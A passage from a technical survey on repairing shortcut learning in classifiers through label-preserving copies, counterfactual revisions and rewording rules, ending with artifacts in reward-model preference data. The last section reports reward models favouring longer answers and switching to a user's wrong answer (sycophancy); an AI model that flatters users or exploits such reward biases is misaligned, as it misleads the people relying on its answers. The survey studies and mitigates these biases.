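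They can't always do this when the edits keep the label. Grey boxes over the aeroplanes predict "runway" as well as the aeroplanes did, just as a placeholder for the header word would predict atheism. The runway model still improved. Plumb and colleagues tested it only on unedited photographs, where the boxes could not have helped it.

On skin images, the results may depend heavily on which class receives the edits. In ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, coloured stickers or patches beside the lesion are linked to the diagnosis. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of correcting image models, including CAIPI's copies. None improved accuracy on the skin images, which was 87.5% with copies and 88.4% without any correction. The copies also barely changed how much the model relied on the patches,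 whose share of the explanation fell from 33.2% to 32.7% by one measure.

Plumb and colleagues had more success on ISIC with SPIRE, which also adds stickers to images that lack them. Average precision on a balanced test rose from 71.0 to 76.4. The dataset has so few malignant lesions with stickers that the test had to use edited images, so the model may have benefited from traces of the editing. Still, the difference between the two results fits the calculation in the header-word example. If Friedrich and colleagues copied only images that had a sticker, almost all of the copies would have been benign, and no malignant lesion without a sticker would have gained one.

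### Incomplete corrections

When the artifact was a patch planted in every class, altered copies worked as well for Friedrich and colleagues as they had for Teso and Kersting. On the clothing pictures, their network scored 58.3% without correction, 87.7% with copies and 89.1% when trained on pictures without patches. On handwritten digits with similar patches, copies raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.9%, about the same as training on clean digits.

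They then varied the quality of the feedback. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each method gained on the clothing pictures:

| | Whole patch marked | Part of the patch marked | Arbitrary areas marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |
| Gradient penalty | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |

Arbitrary marks do little harm when altered copies are added, which is reassuring because a person may object to the wrong thing. But the copies are nearly useless when the person marks only part of the patch, because the rest remains in the copy and its shade still indicates the class. The penalty, by contrast, makes the network less sensitive to the marked pixels, and this seems to carry over to the rest of the patch.

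This is a serious weakness because people's corrections tend to be incomplete. It probably applies to text too. If a post contains both a header word and its author's name, and the person marks only the header word, every copy still contains the name.

Copies also needed more feedback than any other method in the comparison, and considerably more than the gradient penalty, which overcame the patch after feedback on a few dozen pictures. Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. They also found that a network that had already trained for 50 epochs on the patches recovered once they added copies, so the copies don't have to be there from the start.

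In *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*, Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023) object that copies of images take up disk space and computing time, and that developers need the original training data to retrain the model. A hospital that buys a finished model may not have that data. A later version of CAIPI, which Teso and colleagues describe, uses a gradient penalty instead of copies, but this works only for models that have gradients.

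### Rewording by rule

Checking one example at a time is slow, and a single decision about a rule can produce thousands of copies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, do this with replacement rules. A rule might replace "movie" with "film", for instance. The repair has four steps:

1. Find small rewordings that keep the meaning of a text but change the model's prediction.
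2. Generalise them into rules and rank the rules by how many predictions they change.
3. Have a person reject the rules that alter the meaning.
4. Apply the remaining rules to the training texts, add the results with their old labels and train again.

The rewording rules caused four times as many mistakes as the faults that human experts had found. Retraining on the reworded texts significantly reduced such mistakes without changing accuracy. The models tested were the leading ones of 2018, and later models may be less sensitive to rewording.

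Rules avoid one problem with CAIPI's copies because rules apply to every matching text, whatever its class. But the direction of the replacement matters. Suppose "film" appears in 60 positive and 40 negative reviews, and "movie" in 40 positive and 60 negative ones. If we add copies that replace "movie" with "film", "film" then appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. "Movie" still appears in 40 positive and 60 negative ones, so it remains a clue to the class. Applying the rule in both directions would balance both words.

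### When no single word is to blame

Rules and marked words suit artifacts that a person can point to. In natural language inference, the fault is often in how two sentences relate. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis looks like part of the premise. They built a test called HANS to check for three such shortcuts:

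- Lexical overlap: all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise. "The professors advised the judge" doesn't entail "The judge advised the professors".
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The professor who introduced the doctors recognized the secretaries" doesn't entail "The doctors recognized the secretaries".
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "Certainly the senators recognized the actor" does entail "The senators recognized the actor", but with "perhaps" in place of "certainly" it would not.

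For each shortcut, HANS has 5,000 pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise and 5,000 where it doesn't. A model that uses the shortcuts gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second wrong. BERT, then among the best models, did very poorly.

Highlighted words are of little use against this fault. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared word scores with influential training examples for a BERT model. The two agreed for the sentiment of film reviews but not for inference. For a HANS pair about a manager and a secretary, the most influential training pairs included several that repeated or rearranged the premise's words and were labelled "entailment". From those pairs, a person can guess what the model has learned.

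Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, used influential examples to decide what to copy. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one "non-entailment" label, and then did the following:

1. They picked five validation pairs by hand, called anchors, that showed lexical overlap or the subsequence pattern.
2. For each anchor, they estimated which training pairs would lower the model's loss on it if they counted for more, and took the top 10 or 20.
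3. One expert scored each of these pairs from 1 (very different from the anchor) to 5 (very similar). "Similar" meant that both had the same kind of shortcut.
4. For every point of the score, they made ten new versions of the training pair by swapping in synonyms or by translating it into another language and back. The label stayed the same.
5. They trained the model further on the new pairs.

A pair with a score of 3 therefore yielded 30 copies. With 20 training pairs per anchor, there could be at most 5,000 copies in all.

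These copies work differently from CAIPI's. They keep the suspicious pattern and change the wording around it. Three of the five anchors have overlapping words and the label "non-entailment", so the training pairs that help with them are presumably of the same kind. Multiplying such pairs gives the model more cases where overlap points to the wrong answer. The results on HANS with 20 training pairs per anchor were:

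| | Entailment, before | Entailment, after | Non-entailment, before | Non-entailment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 99.56% | 92.70% | 0.98% | 20.76% |
| Subsequence | 100.00% | 99.24% | 1.30% | 18.80% |
| Constituent | 99.02% | 90.82% | 5.74% | 41.58% |

The improvement on non-entailment is large for five anchors and one round of feedback. It is also larger than the loss on entailment, so overall accuracy rose from about 50% to 57% on the lexical-overlap pairs and from 52% to 66% on the constituent pairs. Accuracy on MultiNLI itself changed little. But the repaired model still relied on the shortcuts, though less than before. For each of the three, it got fewer than half of the non-entailment pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

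Both the expert's scores and the choice of anchors mattered. When every training pair automatically got a score of 5, which meant more copies, accuracy on non-entailment cases with lexical overlap was only 3.76%. With the expert's scores but random anchors, it was 2.06%. Zylberajch and colleagues explain that pairs linked to random anchors are hard to compare because many contain several shortcuts or none.

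The people who picked the anchors knew which shortcuts HANS tests, so the experiment shows that copies can weaken an already identified fault, but not that the method would find one. With a single expert, it is also unclear how much the scores would vary from person to person. BERT is small by current standards, so its accuracy on HANS doesn't indicate how often a newer model would make these mistakes.

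### Work since 2025

Most recent studies have applied the idea to images or done without human feedback. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, used CAIPI on a model that labels photographs of people as male or female and tends to rely on the background. In each round they chose five photographs and made one, three or five copies of each, altering everything except the person, for instance by inverting or shifting the colours. The outlines of the people came from existing annotations, so again no human gave feedback.

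They measured how much the areas that the model used overlapped with the person in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any correction, the overlap was 0.316 and accuracy was 74.58%. When they chose photographs that the model had classified correctly and with high confidence, adding five altered copies of each raised the overlap to 0.502, the best result for any method, but accuracy fell to 66.10%. Only one version of CAIPI improved accuracy, to 75.42%, a gain of about two photographs in a test set of 257.

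This is held-out accuracy, so it should fall somewhat if the background really did predict the label. But more than eight points is a lot, and without a test set in which backgrounds and labels are related differently, we can't tell whether the model stopped relying on the background or became worse in general. It may also have learned patterns from the strangely coloured copies that don't apply to ordinary photographs. Combining copies with a gradient penalty, as Friedrich and colleagues had proposed, looks like a better compromise. With one copy per photograph, this combination reached an overlap of 0.487 and an accuracy of 73.32%.

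Choosing confident predictions worked better in most cases than choosing uncertain ones, which is the usual practice in CAIPI. The example corpus shows a possible reason. The model's predictions are confident for the 40 posts with the header word and uncertain for the other 160, so someone who checks the uncertain ones first sees all 160 posts without the artifact before reaching one that has it. Checking the most confident predictions first is therefore a better way to find those that are right for the wrong reasons.

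Automatic versions use the model's explanation to choose what to change. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) uses a map of the image regions behind a prediction to guide which regions to replace, and feeds the altered images back into training. For text, *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) starts from a model that selects the words behind each label and generates altered documents over several rounds, without human annotation. The researchers acknowledge that the model often selects words poorly, so they started from the best of three runs. They also acknowledge that the new documents may contain false statements.

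Automation removes the need for people to give feedback, which was the main drawback in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison. But without a person, nothing in the process can recognise that a header word has nothing to do with religion. An explanation can identify the words that a model uses, but a program that treats the most influential ones as the reason for the label would leave the header word unchanged and alter the rest of the post.

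## Rewriting examples so that the label changes

In counterfactual revision, a person changes the part of an example that is a reason for its label, just enough to make a different label correct, and leaves everything else alone. Any artifact in the unchanged text then occurs with both labels, so nobody has to notice it. Making a useful label-preserving copy, by contrast, requires someone to know which part of the example is irrelevant.

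Suppose an editor takes one of the 40 atheism posts with the header word and rewrites its argument so that it defends Christianity, without touching the header. If editors revise all 200 posts in this way and add the results to the originals, the corpus looks like this:

| | Atheism | Christianity | Share that is atheism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts with the header word | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Revisions of those posts | 0 | 40 | 0% |
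| All posts with the header word | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| All posts without it | 160 | 160 | 50% |

Among examples containing the header word, the share labelled "atheism" falls from 100% to 50%. Switching the header word in copies, as in the previous section, had the same effect, but someone had to identify the word first, whereas the editors here only need to understand the arguments.

They have to keep the header when they rewrite a post. If they deleted it, the word would still appear in 40 atheism posts and no Christianity posts. Revising only the 40 posts with the word wouldn't be enough. Posts with the word would then be split evenly between the two labels, but 100 of the 160 posts without it would still be about Christianity, so a missing header would still suggest that label.

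### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton created the best-known datasets of this kind for *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) by paying crowd workers to revise texts. The workers saw each text and its label, but not what any model had relied on. So unlike the debugging loop described at the beginning, the original method doesn't start from an explanation of a model.

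The researchers told workers to edit each film review so that the opposite label became correct, while keeping the review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives, while others added sarcastic quotation marks or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers revised each review. The researchers read all the revisions, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review at random, which gave them 2,440 originals and 2,440 revisions.

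For natural language inference, workers revised the hypothesis and, separately, the premise, once for each of the two other labels, so every pair has four revisions. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data, which left 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 revisions. The whole project cost $10,778, or about 94 cents for each revision they kept. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence.

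Kaushik and colleagues then trained several classifiers on film reviews. The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM) and of BERT on original and revised test reviews:

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both together (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
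| 3,414 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones, partly because it had learned to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so in the revised reviews they appear with the opposite label. Training on revised reviews alone therefore teaches the same false associations in reverse. Only training on both kinds cancels them out, and accuracy on original reviews is then less than two points lower than when training on the same total number of original reviews.

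The revised test reviews came from the same workers and instructions as the revised training reviews, so they are an easy test. Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts are a better one. With the training set held at 3,414 reviews, including the revisions raised the SVM's accuracy on these sources by 2.4 to 5.8 points and BERT's by 3.6 to 5.1 points. Across five kinds of classifier and the three sources, the revisions helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, these comparisons match the number of training reviews, not their cost. Film reviews often come with a star rating that can serve as the label, so another thousand ordinary reviews would cost far less than a thousand revisions.

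The inference results followed the same pattern. BERT trained on 8,330 pairs, a fifth of them original and the rest revised, scored 73.5% on SNLI's test pairs and 67.1% on revised pairs. When trained on 8,330 original pairs, it scored 77.8% on SNLI's test pairs and 55.4% on revised ones. Even with half a million original pairs, it scored only 64.3% on the revised ones.

A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,330 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixture. Accuracy fell because the same hypothesis appears with all three labels when workers revise the premise and leave the hypothesis unchanged, so the hypothesis alone can't be used to predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues tested these models only on SNLI and its revisions.

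### Revisions that start from a model

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, asked people to mark words and left the rewriting to a program. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a logistic regression classifier on the original reviews.
2. Have people mark the words that are a determining factor in a review's label, which Wang and Culotta call causal terms.
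3. Look up antonyms for these words, and keep those whose weight in the classifier has the opposite sign.
4. Replace every marked word in a review with an antonym and reverse the label.
5. Train again on the originals and the new reviews together.

Replacing "boring" with "interesting" makes "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" a positive sentence. "Free" appears in both the negative and the positive version, so it becomes a weaker sign of a bad review, and its weight went from −1.41 to −0.92.

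Two students marked the words. In one version they chose only from words with large weights in the classifier, which makes their answers feedback on an explanation. In the other, they went through the whole vocabulary and marked fewer than 300 words per dataset. The results for full-length film reviews and for sentences from Kindle book reviews were:

| Examples added to the originals | Film, original | Film, revised | Kindle, original | Kindle, revised |
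|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Swaps of words marked among the classifier's top words (65 film, 76 Kindle) | 76.0% | 81.8% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| Swaps of words marked in the whole vocabulary (282 film, 264 Kindle) | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| 1,707 revisions by crowd workers | 81.8% | 86.9% | – | – |

On revised film reviews, a list of 282 words did nearly as well as 1,707 rewritten reviews, which would take about 142 hours to write at five minutes each. About 100 words would probably have been enough, since accuracy levelled off after that. Most of the gain came from the 65 words chosen from the classifier's own list. These results are good evidence that feedback on an explanation can replace much of the rewriting for a task like sentiment classification, where most of the important words have opposites.

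But the swaps lowered accuracy on original reviews, by more than four points for films and almost 14 for Kindle sentences when the students used the whole vocabulary. Wang and Culotta attribute this loss to the classifier's weaker reliance on spurious correlations. But the crowd workers' revisions also weakened those correlations and caused no such loss, so some of the damage probably came from bad swaps. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a reviewer calls it amazing that the makers of a feeble adaptation dared to use the title *Wuthering Heights*. The program replaces "amazing" with "unimpressive" and labels the sentence positive, although it is as hostile as before.

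*Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) presents a dashboard for natural language inference that keeps a person involved throughout. The dashboard first picks out SNLI pairs that were hard for a RoBERTa model and whose closest neighbours have a different label. The user sees the neighbours and their labels, along with the model's confidence in the right answer over the course of training, and tries to work out what misled the model.

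In one such pair, the premise describes a man wearing only red pants and the hypothesis describes him wearing a black shirt. The pair is labelled a contradiction because of the word "only", but the model predicted neutral. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to label a hypothesis neutral whenever it adds a detail missing from the premise. Once the user has spotted the pattern, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, drafts a new pair of the same kind. The user corrects the draft and labels it. The dashboard then estimates how hard the pair would be for the model, and the user can revise it again.

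Like minimal revisions, these new pairs show a familiar pattern with an unfamiliar label. An inference model trained on WaNLI, a dataset meant to make such models more robust, got only about 30% of a small set of them right. A low score was to be expected, since the users had been looking for hard examples. Chan and colleagues show how people can find a fault and write examples against it, but they didn't train a model on the new pairs, so their work doesn't show whether the examples repair the fault.

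### A causal account

Why should leaving a word alone make a model ignore it? A follow-up by the researchers who collected the revisions, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, answers this with a small linear model. Let x₁ be the opinion that a review expresses, x₂ its genre and y its label. A hidden common cause z links opinion and genre:

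x₁ = b·z + noise, x₂ = c·z + noise, y = a·x₁ + noise

Only the opinion affects the label. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a linear regression sees x₁ exactly, it gives the opinion a weight of a and the genre a weight of zero. The genre adds nothing once the opinion is known.
2. If it sees only a blurred version of x₁, the genre becomes useful, because it carries information about z and so about the true opinion. When a, b, c and all the variances are 1, including that of the blur, the weights are 0.6 for the opinion and 0.2 for the genre.
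3. An editor who reverses the opinion and keeps the genre breaks the link between them. In the combined data, x₂ has no connection with x₁ or y, and its weight is zero even if x₁ is blurred.

A classifier reads the words of a review exactly, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the opinion imperfectly, and that this has a similar effect to the blur. They reach the same conclusion for a version in which the writer's opinion causes the words, instead of the words causing the label. They acknowledge that the account is speculative and that real text is much messier.

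It does make a testable prediction. If the words that editors changed correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should do the most harm on reviews from other sources. Replacing the words that editors left alone should do less harm there, or even help.

Replacing the edited words lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, although reviews contain far more unedited words than edited ones. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced and by 13.6 when the unedited words were replaced. The results support the claim that edited words carry the information that transfers to other reviews. The evidence that unedited words do harm is weaker, since BERT was worse off without them. When the words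 were chosen using attention or gradient scores instead of by people, the predicted pattern didn't appear.

### The comparison with ordinary data

The original inference experiment left out the obvious question of what else the money could have bought. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets of pairs:

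- the 8,300 original and revised pairs from Kaushik and colleagues' training data;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random five times;
- the 1,700 original pairs without their revisions.

Huang and colleagues trained 20 models on each set and tested them on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from ten sources. The models trained with revisions did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The result was the same on most sets of deliberately difficult pairs. They cite a similar finding by Khashabi and colleagues for questions about a passage, and evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, there is little reason to pay for revisions as training data for this task.

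Lack of variety may be the cause. Revisions repeat most of the original wording, so the set with revisions contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

In one test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, models trained on originals and their revisions did worse than models trained on the same originals alone. The added phrase introduces a negation without changing how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' own counts fit this, since "no" was among the words that workers inserted most often when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

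The film-review comparison also used equal amounts of data, and training on the revised reviews worked better on almost every outside source. The effect probably depends on the task. People praise and criticise kitchen appliances in much the same words as films, so a model that has learned to attend to those words can use them on other kinds of reviews. In natural language inference, almost any word can decide the label, and a few thousand revisions cover only some of the possibilities.

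### Reasons that nobody edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, turn this into a general argument. Suppose "secular" is a fair clue to the class, appearing in 50 atheism posts of the example corpus and no Christianity posts. An editor can make one of these posts defend Christianity by rewriting its claims about God, but leave in a sentence about the secular state. If all the editors do this, "secular" ends up in 50 posts of each class, just as the header word ends up in 40, and neither word helps the model predict the class.

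Their mathematical version has a label y of 1 or −1, two real reasons r₁ and r₂, and an artifact s. On average, the three features have the values yμ₁, yμ₂ and yμₛ. Editors reverse only r₁:

1. An original example with label y has r₂ near yμ₂ and s near yμₛ.
2. Its revision has the label −y, but r₂ and s keep their values.
3. Across the pair, each value of r₂ or s occurs once with each label, so neither is correlated with the label.
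4. Linear regression gives both of them a weight of zero.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the evidence the editors' chosen feature carries. In one example, each feature has noise of variance 1, μ₁² + μ₂² = 1 and μₛ² = 1. An ideal model would use both real reasons and ignore the artifact. On test data where the artifact is random, the mean squared difference from this ideal is 0.17 for a model trained on the originals alone. Revisions reduce the difference to 0.03 if r₁ accounts for 90% of μ₁² + μ₂², but increase it to 0.30 if r₁ accounts for 25%.

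To see whether this happens with real sentences, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' inference revisions by the kind of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 revisions of a single kind, and compared it with training on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs for different kinds of edit:

| Training pairs | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Negation changed |
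|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on examples edited by inserting words beat those trained on ordinary pairs when the test edits inserted or deleted words, but did worse on every other kind of edit. They were 14 points behind on negation. Training on replaced phrases transferred better to other kinds of edit, presumably because this category is broad and overlaps with the others. But in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on replaced words also improved accuracy on every other kind of edit.

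Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He mixed in more kinds of edit while keeping the number of inference pairs at 1,400. Collecting more revisions worked less well. Revised data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. After that, the ordinary data kept adding new reasons for a label, while the revisions seem to have repeated the same kinds of edit. On BoolQ, collecting more revisions lowered the score on questions from another dataset.

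Joshi and He also found, as Huang and colleagues had suspected, that the revisions increased the proportion of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word. On MultiNLI pairs where the hypothesis had a negation word but did not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training with revisions and 63.3% after training with ordinary data. The revisions also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment.

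This is consistent with the finding that revisions made hypotheses alone much less informative, because revision balances only the text that editors leave unchanged. Workers tended to use "no" when they revised hypotheses, just as SNLI's workers had when they wrote them, so the edits reintroduced the old artifact.

### More varied and looser rewriting

One remedy is to collect more varied edits. Kaushik and colleagues already had varied edits that they didn't use. When two workers revised the same film review, their edits overlapped at only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed. The overlap was 42% for short reviews and 16% for the longest. Keeping both revisions would have shown the model more of the reasons behind a label at no extra cost, though the second revision would still have added little new vocabulary.

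Joshi and He propose having a language model write varied revisions and people label them. Early attempts to leave people out did poorly. In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues tried four systems that rewrite a text in the opposite sentiment. An SVM trained on originals and these rewrites scored between 62.9% and 74.3% on Amazon reviews. It scored 74.5% when trained on the same number of ordinary reviews and 79.3% with human revisions.

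Howard and colleagues had more success by giving up the smallest possible edit. Their system rewrites a sentence from a film review in three steps:

1. It extracts the things the sentence is about, such as "movie" or "plot devices", by matching its phrases to a database of concepts.
2. It takes a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that has trained further on reviews of only the opposite sentiment.
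3. It has this model write a new sentence that starts like the original, and steers the choice of words so that the extracted phrases appear.

The table compares RoBERTa models trained on the same total number of sentences, 8,173. Except in the first row, 2,203 of these were revisions.

| Source of revisions | Revised film reviews | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
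| Antonym swaps | 94.2% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Looser machine rewriting | 94.8% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Crowd workers | 96.1% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

The looser rewrites beat the antonym swaps in every test and matched or slightly exceeded the crowd workers' revisions on Yelp and Amazon. The comparison slightly favours the looser rewrites because GPT-2 had learned each sentiment from another labelled collection of film reviews, which the other methods didn't use.

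Howard and colleagues also read a sample of 50 rewrites and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. If that holds for all 2,203 rewrites, roughly 1,100 of the training sentences had a wrong or doubtful label. The rewrites still helped, which is surprising, and some of the benefit may have come from their varied wording rather than from correctly reversed sentiment.

Allowing looser rewrites helps only up to a point. When rewrites no longer had to mention the same things as the original, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary film reviews. Among rewrites that did mention them, those closer to the original worked slightly better in most tests. Increasing the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 kept improving results on contrast sets, which are test examples that experts have revised, but not on Amazon reviews. Joshi and He found the same levelling-off with human revisions.

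A person could easily have caught the failed reversals, so the most sensible approach seems to be to have a language model draft revisions and a person check the labels, as in Chan and colleagues' dashboard. This gives more varied revisions than hurried crowd workers do, and fewer wrong labels than a program working alone. The evidence for it is still indirect, because Howard and colleagues trained on unchecked rewrites, while Chan and colleagues checked theirs but didn't train on them.

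Another reply, *PairCFR* (2024), changes how the model learns from the revisions. It still uses the film reviews and inference pairs from 2019, but applies contrastive learning to each original and its revision, so that the model learns by comparing examples with one another.

### Stronger models gain less

The benefit of revising examples has shrunk as pretrained models have improved. In Joshi and He's experiments, BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI with revised data and 59.7% with the same amount of ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with revised data and 73.8% with ordinary data. For sentiment, revisions by crowd workers had raised BERT's accuracy on Yelp by about four points in 2019. When Howard and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, RoBERTa gained nothing on Yelp, 1.5 points on Amazon and 2.4 on Twitter. The two sentiment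 experiments also differ in other ways, including the amount of training data, but they too show a smaller benefit for RoBERTa than for BERT.

A likely reason is that more pretraining exposes a model to "horror" in glowing reviews and "no" in sentences that contradict nothing, so it needs fewer examples to learn that these words can mislead. All of these models date from before 2021, so the results don't show whether any gain persists for the models of 2025 and 2026. The trend suggests that a few thousand general-purpose revisions would do little for them. Revisions that target a known fault in a particular model could still be worth the effort, especially when the fault comes from the developer's own small dataset and pretraining doesn't prevent it.

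Current language models write far more fluent revisions than GPT-2, and the 2025 work on inference that combined balancing with machine-written examples relies on this. But fluent revisions can still contain artifacts, as GPT-4's hypotheses did, and a person who checks revisions one at a time won't see a pattern spread across thousands of them. Training a hypothesis-only classifier on the revisions before adding them to the data would be an easy way to catch such a pattern.

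## Correcting the comparison data that trains language models

Researchers designed the methods described so far for datasets in which every example has its own label. Developers of language models also use comparison data, in which each item is a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. In this data, an artifact is a difference between the two answers that often predicts which one people prefer but isn't a good reason to prefer it. For example, annotators may pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough.

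### How comparisons become rewards

Developers usually train a reward model on the comparisons. This is a network that gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), called its reward. The standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training minimises the preference loss, added up over all pairs:

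loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. If both get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers it, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so a feature that both answers share has no effect on it.

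Developers then use the reward model to train the language model to write answers with high rewards, or they have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N selection. Both procedures favour answers with any feature that raises the reward, including features that shouldn't raise it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this kind of training turns a slight preference for length in the data into a much larger one.

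### Length, formatting and agreement

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. The preferred answer was the longer one around 60% of the time, so always choosing the longer answer would be more accurate than guessing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures how much reward models favour extra paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type.

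Agreement with the user is harder to count. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research that found people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. Reward models show the same tendency, known as sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which five reward models had favoured the right answer and added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong one. On school mathematics problems, the models switched to the user's answer between 25% and 87% of the time.

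Some of the preference for length may come from outside the comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of the labels were swapped at random. Labels that are half wrong carry no information, so the model must have got this preference elsewhere, such as from its earlier training. Removing an artifact from the comparisons can't correct this preference, although adding pairs that penalise length might.

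### Swapping, dropping or tying a pair

Suppose we replace the 200 posts in the example corpus with answers to 100 prompts, so that 100 preferred answers replace the atheism posts and 100 rejected answers replace the Christianity posts. A stock opening, "Sure, here is the response:", replaces the header word and begins 40 of the preferred answers and none of the rejected ones. A reward model that relies only on this phrase ranks those 40 pairs correctly and chooses at random on the other 60, so its accuracy is about 70%.

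Now suppose that annotators chose the worse answer in 10 of the 40 pairs. A reviewer who finds these pairs can drop them, mark them as ties or swap the two answers. A tie counts as half a win for each answer. If the model sees only the phrase, the extra reward b that it learns to give for it satisfies σ(b) = the share in the fourth column:

| The 10 wrong pairs | Only the preferred answer has the phrase | Only the rejected answer has it | Share won by the answer with the phrase | Extra reward for the phrase |
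|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 40 | 0 | 100% | grows without limit |
| Dropped | 30 | 0 | 100% | grows without limit |
| Marked as ties | 35 | 5 | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| Swapped | 30 | 10 | 75% | 1.10 |

Dropping the wrong pairs does not weaken the artifact, because the response containing the phrase is still preferred in every remaining pair. Swapping the labels on the wrong pairs helps most, but it is also the riskiest choice if the reviewer is wrong. As with posts, correcting labels weakens the artifact only to the extent that the wrong labels contributed to it.

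To find such pairs, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, put the preference loss into the influence formula. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people judged how helpful answers were, and swapped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer answer was marked as preferred. In a second version, they swapped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, which they identified using scores from two language models. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and ranked the training pairs by how much each raised the loss on a small validation set. This set contained only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer or, for the sycophancy version, the less sycophantic one.

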